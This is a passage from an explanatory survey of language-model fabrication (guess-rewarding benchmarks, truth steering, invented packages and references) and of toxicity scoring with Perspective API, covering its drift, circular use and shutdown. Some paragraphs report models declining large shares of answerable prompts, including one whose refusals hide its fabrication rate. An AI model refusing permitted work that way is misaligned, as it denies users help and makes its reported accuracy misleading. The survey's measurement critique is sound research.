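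*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework has no real concept of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. This matters less for birthdays, where almost any invented date is wrong, than for arithmetic or scientific reasoning, where a model can produce new, correct statements. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that follow from rules.

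A more serious limitation, at least for Galactica, is that the bound doesn't predict invented references. Kalai and Vempala explain that most papers appear in many places, such as other papers' bibliographies and their authors' websites, so few references should occur only once. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. Some prompts also have no accurate continuation, such as an encyclopedia article about Soviet bears in space, but the article's style still calls for references.

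Newer models made similar errors. In May 2025, three chatbots without web search each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

Cleaning a corpus still helps with falsehoods that a model copies, such as claims from the unreliable news sites in GPT-2's corpus. It can't add missing facts or make the model better at storing the facts the corpus contains.

### Tests that reward guessing

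Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70 to the first model's 60, even though it gave 30 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score only 40.

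The researchers propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so the model should abstain. The researchers want the major benchmarks to adopt this rule, because an additional hallucination test would have little influence while all the others reward guessing.

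The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper doesn't show how much fabrication those incentives cause. Developers also have other reasons to want confident answers. For example, users may prefer a model that always gives one.

### Steering toward the truth

If developers can steer a model away from toxicity, they might be able to steer it toward truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* tested this in 2023, before Li and colleagues used the same method on their 4chan models. A probe on the best single attention head distinguished true from false TruthfulQA answers with 83.3 percent accuracy. The researchers then steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 7B to follow instructions:

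| Model | True and informative | True | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca, steered | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna, steered | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 |

The first column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always answering "I have no comment". Steering doubled Alpaca's score but raised its perplexity from about 13 to 19. Vicuna's perplexity doubled, and its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Stronger steering produced more "no comment" answers.

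On the original LLaMA model, the simpler method of putting sample questions and answers in the prompt raised the combined score from 30.5 to 49.5 percent, while steering with the same amount of data raised it to 43.5 percent. Using both raised it to 51.4 percent.

Without any new adjustment, the steering also improved accuracy slightly on other tests, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on real questions from Google users and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on trivia. Both tests only checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one, so the results are weak evidence of what it would make up when writing freely.

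The analogy between fabrication and toxicity is weak. A classifier can usually recognize an insult from the text alone, although reclaimed slurs are an exception. Checking a factual claim requires information about the world, because a sentence like "The minister resigned on Tuesday" reads the same whether or not it happened. A probe inside the model can use only what the model has learned. That may be enough for common misconceptions, because the training text often contains both the myth and the correction, and steering can favor the correction. But steering can't supply a fact that was missing from the training text, such as someone's birthday.

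Steering a model toward expressing uncertainty is more realistic. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and research than about obscure real ones. They seem to be fairly good at detecting unknown names, but worse at detecting when they have too little information about a real one. Galactica's fake papers by real scientists probably fall into this harder category. Models also declined far more often when they had to give short answers than when they wrote at length, as Galactica did.

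### Fabrication in 2026

How often current models fabricate depends heavily on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Attackers can exploit these recommendations by publishing malware under the invented names. The five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 percent, so the best result had not improved in two years.

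Fabrication rates were much higher on questions about AI governance in different countries. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) reports rates from 61 percent for Mistral Large 3 to 85 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. These were not leading models, and the questions probably concerned documents that few web pages discuss.

Models rarely signal that they are making something up. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were impossible to fulfill or involved things that don't exist. In every model, confident fabrication was the most common kind of hallucination. Some answers included version numbers or quotations from a manufacturer's manual. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates expressed doubt in 29 percent of their hallucinations, compared with 4 percent for the two oldest models.

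Models fabricate less when they decline to answer some questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8 percent of the questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30 percent and declined the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7 percent. They would score the same on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, so developers do train models to abstain despite the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe. However, declining that often also makes a model much less useful.

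Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the test of software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses with an invented package, at 2.15 percent, but it refused almost a third of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, the share was about 3.1 percent. Invented packages also made up a larger share of its package mentions than of any other model's.

The other main remedy is retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Taylor and colleagues had already recommended it for detailed facts, although they tested how far Galactica could get without it. Retrieval can supply facts that the training text lacked or that the model failed to store. Kalai and colleagues caution that a model may still guess when the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't prevent counting or calculation mistakes. Models also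 sometimes add claims that aren't in the documents they were given.

Invented references are among the easiest fabrications to catch, because a program can look up each one in a catalog before the user sees it. This check works much like a toxicity filter on the model's output, except that it uses an outside record instead of the text alone. It would have caught most of Galactica's nonexistent papers, but it would have missed real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

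## The shutdown of Perspective API

There is no definitive list of toxic sentences to check a model's output against, so most researchers have relied on toxicity scores from Perspective API. Google's Jigsaw unit will shut it down at the end of 2026, and after that nobody will be able to repeat most of the field's toxicity measurements. Many of these measurements were already hard to compare because Jigsaw sometimes changed the model behind the scores without telling users.

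### From comment sections to language models

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective API to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw wanted to help websites moderate their comments. It worked with Wikipedia and The New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments, and launched Perspective in 2017. A website sends a text and gets back scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threats and insults. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day.

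Researchers and companies began using Perspective for language models later. Gehman and colleagues built their 2020 test around it, and other teams adopted the test. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output or to clean training data. As results on Perspective's scale accumulated, other teams had more reason to use it too.

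Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool and that it wants to work on new challenges. That reasoning makes sense for a newspaper, which can have a general language model check its comments, but it doesn't help researchers who need new results measured on the same scale as old ones. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool.

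*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to measure the tone of online discussions. Another 83 mostly use it as a baseline for other classifiers, and 18 examine Perspective itself. The true total is probably higher, since the team found 12 of the papers only by tracing where datasets had come from.

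### Two definitions of toxicity

Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the people who labeled the training comments were told to mark a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

Because of the "or", the annotators' instructions cover much more text than the published definition, including comments that are only rude or only likely to drive people away. If someone calls a friend an idiot for a silly joke and both laugh, the comment is rude but drives nobody away. Someone who politely posts the same long complaint under every article may drive people away without being rude.

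Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity makes people leave. They cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media when researchers hid toxic posts from them. But abuse could well hold readers' attention and still keep some of them from commenting. In a survey Jigsaw had relied on, 27 percent of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Whether toxicity discourages people from taking part hardly matters in most tests of language models, because a continuation of half a sentence isn't part of any discussion.

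The score itself is also easy to misread. Jigsaw describes it as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. According to release notes from 2017 that Hartmann and colleagues cite, however, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. If the scores are accurate for such a collection, Bayes' rule converts them for any other:

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × t/(1 − t)

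Here s is the score and t is the share of toxic texts in the new collection. If 1 percent of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, of being toxic, a probability of about 8 percent. A web page that scores 0.08, which DeepMind's strictest filter would delete, has less than a one in a thousand chance of being toxic. That filter was therefore even stricter than it appears from its threshold, unless Jigsaw changed the adjustment in later versions.

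### Scoring text on its own

At least ten people labeled each training comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Perspective also scores comments without that context. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, people judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they had contextual information. Jigsaw had helped build a dataset whose annotators could read the previous comment, but Perspective continued to score single texts.

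Researchers who test language models usually remove even more context by scoring the continuation without the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The best thing about our immigrant neighbors is that" and the model continues with "they will all be gone soon". The continuation is harmless by itself, so it would probably get a low score. A continuation that quotes a slur to condemn it would probably get a high score.

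Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. The limit would not affect a continuation of 20 tokens, but web pages are usually longer than 501 characters, so a team that submitted whole pages would have filtered them by roughly their first 80 words.

### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw published numbered versions of its toxicity model until August 2018. After it stopped, users could not request an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all.

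Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring existing texts again. They began with the sentences behind RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman's team had spread evenly over the scale. By February 2023 the distribution looked very different:

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
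|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net drop of 49 percent in toxic prompts, but their counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46 percent.

Many of the old scores had been wrong. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the prompts whose scores rose the most contained compound or unusually spelled swearwords, such as "fucktons". The older model processed whole words, while a version that Jigsaw described in 2022 processes individual characters. This difference probably explains both the drops and the rises, since a character-based model can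 recognize a familiar swearword inside a longer word and has less trouble with rare words.

So Perspective probably improved, but its old and new scores still can't be compared. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, was only about six months old when Pozzobon's team rescored its outputs in April 2023. The main toxicity measure changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic.

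The large changes in rank reflect small changes in toxicity scores. The share of toxic outputs from text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart, so a small change in score could move a model many places. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places although its score stayed the same. The least toxic models kept roughly their old ranks.

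Copying scores from earlier papers is a bigger problem. A paper on UDDIA, a steering method from late 2022, compared its new scores with older ones taken from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, only a few months after the original scoring. The older methods' scores also fell, and relative to them UDDIA looked worse than it had in its own paper, while DAPT looked better. When scores fall across all methods, a new method can appear to beat an older published result even if it has no effect on toxicity.

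The drift also appears in results for plain GPT-2 Large. DExperts reported a toxicity probability of 0.520 for it in 2021, and Weng and colleagues reported 0.254 in 2025, each on 10,000 prompts. The perplexity of its output was almost identical in the two tests (25.45 and 25.57), so the model was probably writing much the same kind of text, and most of the difference likely comes from changes in Perspective.

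Rescoring only the model's output causes another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they keep the 2020 labels, the toxic group includes thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which rarely lead to abusive output, so models seem to handle toxic prompts better than they do. When Pozzobon's team also updated the prompt labels, measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts.

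### How a shared error becomes a good score

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious objection concerns experiments that use Perspective more than once. Suppose it wrongly gives high scores to harmless sentences about gay people. The error can then pass through a whole project:

1. Developers delete the pages that Perspective flags. The model reads fewer harmless sentences about gay people and becomes less likely to write them.
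2. Researchers use Perspective's scores to label examples for a steering model. The steering model learns to avoid the same sentences.
3. Researchers score the output with Perspective. It contains few sentences about gay people, so it gets a low toxicity score.

For example, suppose an untreated model writes 1,000 texts, including 30 insults and 20 harmless texts about gay people. Perspective flags 25 of the insults and all 20 harmless texts. One method removes exactly what Perspective flags, and a perfect method removes exactly the insults:

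| | Insults left | Harmless texts lost | Texts that Perspective flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Method guided by Perspective | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Perfect method | 0 | 0 | 20 |

By Perspective's scores, the perfect method is clearly the worse of the two.

Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how large this effect is in practice. Coalson and colleagues' results for IF-Guide give some idea. The method reduced toxicity ninefold when measured with the classifier that had guided it, but 2.4-fold when measured with a different classifier.

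One of Hartmann and colleagues' examples, DExperts, is also less circular than they suggest. They list it among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but its guide models learned from comments that people had labeled.

### Which results are still reliable

The circularity weakens experiments most when Perspective both guided the method and scored the result. This was the case for DeepMind's training filters, the further pretraining on clean pages in Gehman's study, and TIDE, with its toxicity probability of 0.003. These methods did reduce toxicity, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Claims that a model is more toxic in one dialect than in another are also weak if they rest on Perspective alone, since it overrates the toxicity of some dialects.

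A comparison is safer when one team scores every method's output at about the same time, because a later change in Perspective then can't favor one method over another. The scores can still favor a method that learned from Perspective or Jigsaw's comments over one that did not, because the first method may share Perspective's errors.

Human ratings give the best protection, and the studies of GeDi, DExperts and DeepMind's filtered models all include some. But these ratings are not fully independent of Perspective. DeepMind's raters used instructions adapted from Jigsaw's, so their ratings can show whether Perspective's scores match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but not whether that definition is a good one.

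Toxicity ratings also depend on who the raters are. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Two panels of careful raters can therefore give the same model different results.

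A second classifier is an independent check on Perspective only if its training data come from a different source. Detoxify, which many researchers use as a check, was trained on Jigsaw's labeled comments. It can reveal errors specific to Perspective's model, but it may repeat errors in the labels.

### What speaks for Perspective

Perspective was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages, so a small university team could score millions of texts. Its quality varied by language, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. It detected hate speech poorly in realistic samples of social media posts, though academic models did even worse.

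Jigsaw was also more open than its competitors. Its researchers reported that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. To correct this bias in Perspective, the researchers added harmless Wikipedia text containing identity terms such as "gay" to the training data. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which included authors from Jigsaw, examined how annotators' identities affect their labels.

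Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for not documenting who the annotators were. This criticism is fair for the main training data, which Jigsaw kept private. But *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public dataset from the early work on the tool, contains more than 100,000 comments with each annotator's labels and some information about the annotators' backgrounds. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because outsiders could study it, and that closed competitors may be just as bad.

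Researchers share the blame for some of the failures. Jigsaw advised websites against fully automated moderation because any such model makes mistakes. Vasserman warned in 2023 that removing too much training data could leave a model unable to talk about some identities. Other researchers have used the toxicity score to measure political incivility, which is different from toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the toxicity score achieved an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coders.

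Human ratings of DeepMind's filtered models roughly matched Perspective's scores, which is decent evidence that Perspective worked for its main use in this field, comparing the average toxicity of models.

### What could replace it

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, which avoids the problem of unannounced retraining. But it covers only seven languages, and according to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. It also inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because it was trained on comments labeled for Jigsaw.

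OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind the endpoint's "latest" label or withdraw the service, so researchers who switched to it would face the same problem they had with Perspective API. The endpoint is also awkward for comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can work from a written policy, so researchers can choose a definition that suits their question. But two teams that use the same model with different policies are measuring different things. Stranisci and colleagues' audit also found that guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Hartmann and colleagues object that people rarely track versions of these policies. A team can fix this by publishing the exact policy and model version it used.

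A general language model can act as a judge in much the same way. It can take the prompt, the earlier conversation and a long definition as input, which Perspective could not. But its verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded, and a commercial model may change or disappear. A judge from the same family as the model it evaluates may also share that model's blind spots. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and instructions, and to prefer open-weight models with clear version numbers.

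They also recommend human labels wherever possible, or a classifier that researchers have calibrated. One simple way to calibrate is to have people read samples of both the texts that the classifier flags and those it passes. Suppose it flags 5 percent of a model's texts, and people judge 60 percent of the flagged texts and 1 percent of the others to be toxic. The estimated rate is

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.040

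After detoxification, the classifier flags only 1 percent of the texts. People now judge 20 percent of those to be toxic, and still 1 percent of the others:

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012

The classifier alone shows a fivefold drop in toxicity, but the actual drop was about threefold. People have to read new samples for every model, because the share of false alarms differs between models. The samples also have to be large, because if 1 percent of unflagged texts are toxic, a sample of 200 unflagged texts contains only about two toxic ones.

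### The archive

To preserve some of the old scale, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. They got scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96 percent of those they submitted, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The resulting archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and nearly two million of the comments in Civil Comments. It contains scores for toxicity and five other attributes, with the time of each request in place of a version number. It leaves out the texts, so researchers must get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

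Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a new classifier matches Perspective as it was in 2026, but not to score new text. A team could train a classifier to imitate the archived scores and use it to score new models' outputs. This would keep results roughly comparable, but a good imitation would also reproduce Perspective's biases. Researchers also can't use the archive to recover the versions of Perspective that produced the results from 2020 or 2021. Those who still have their models' old outputs can rescore them with Perspective until December 31.

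Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the guidelines it gave annotators, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it gave its testing platform Dynabench to the nonprofit MLCommons. Jigsaw mentions no such plan in its notice and refers users only to "various tools" inspired by Perspective.
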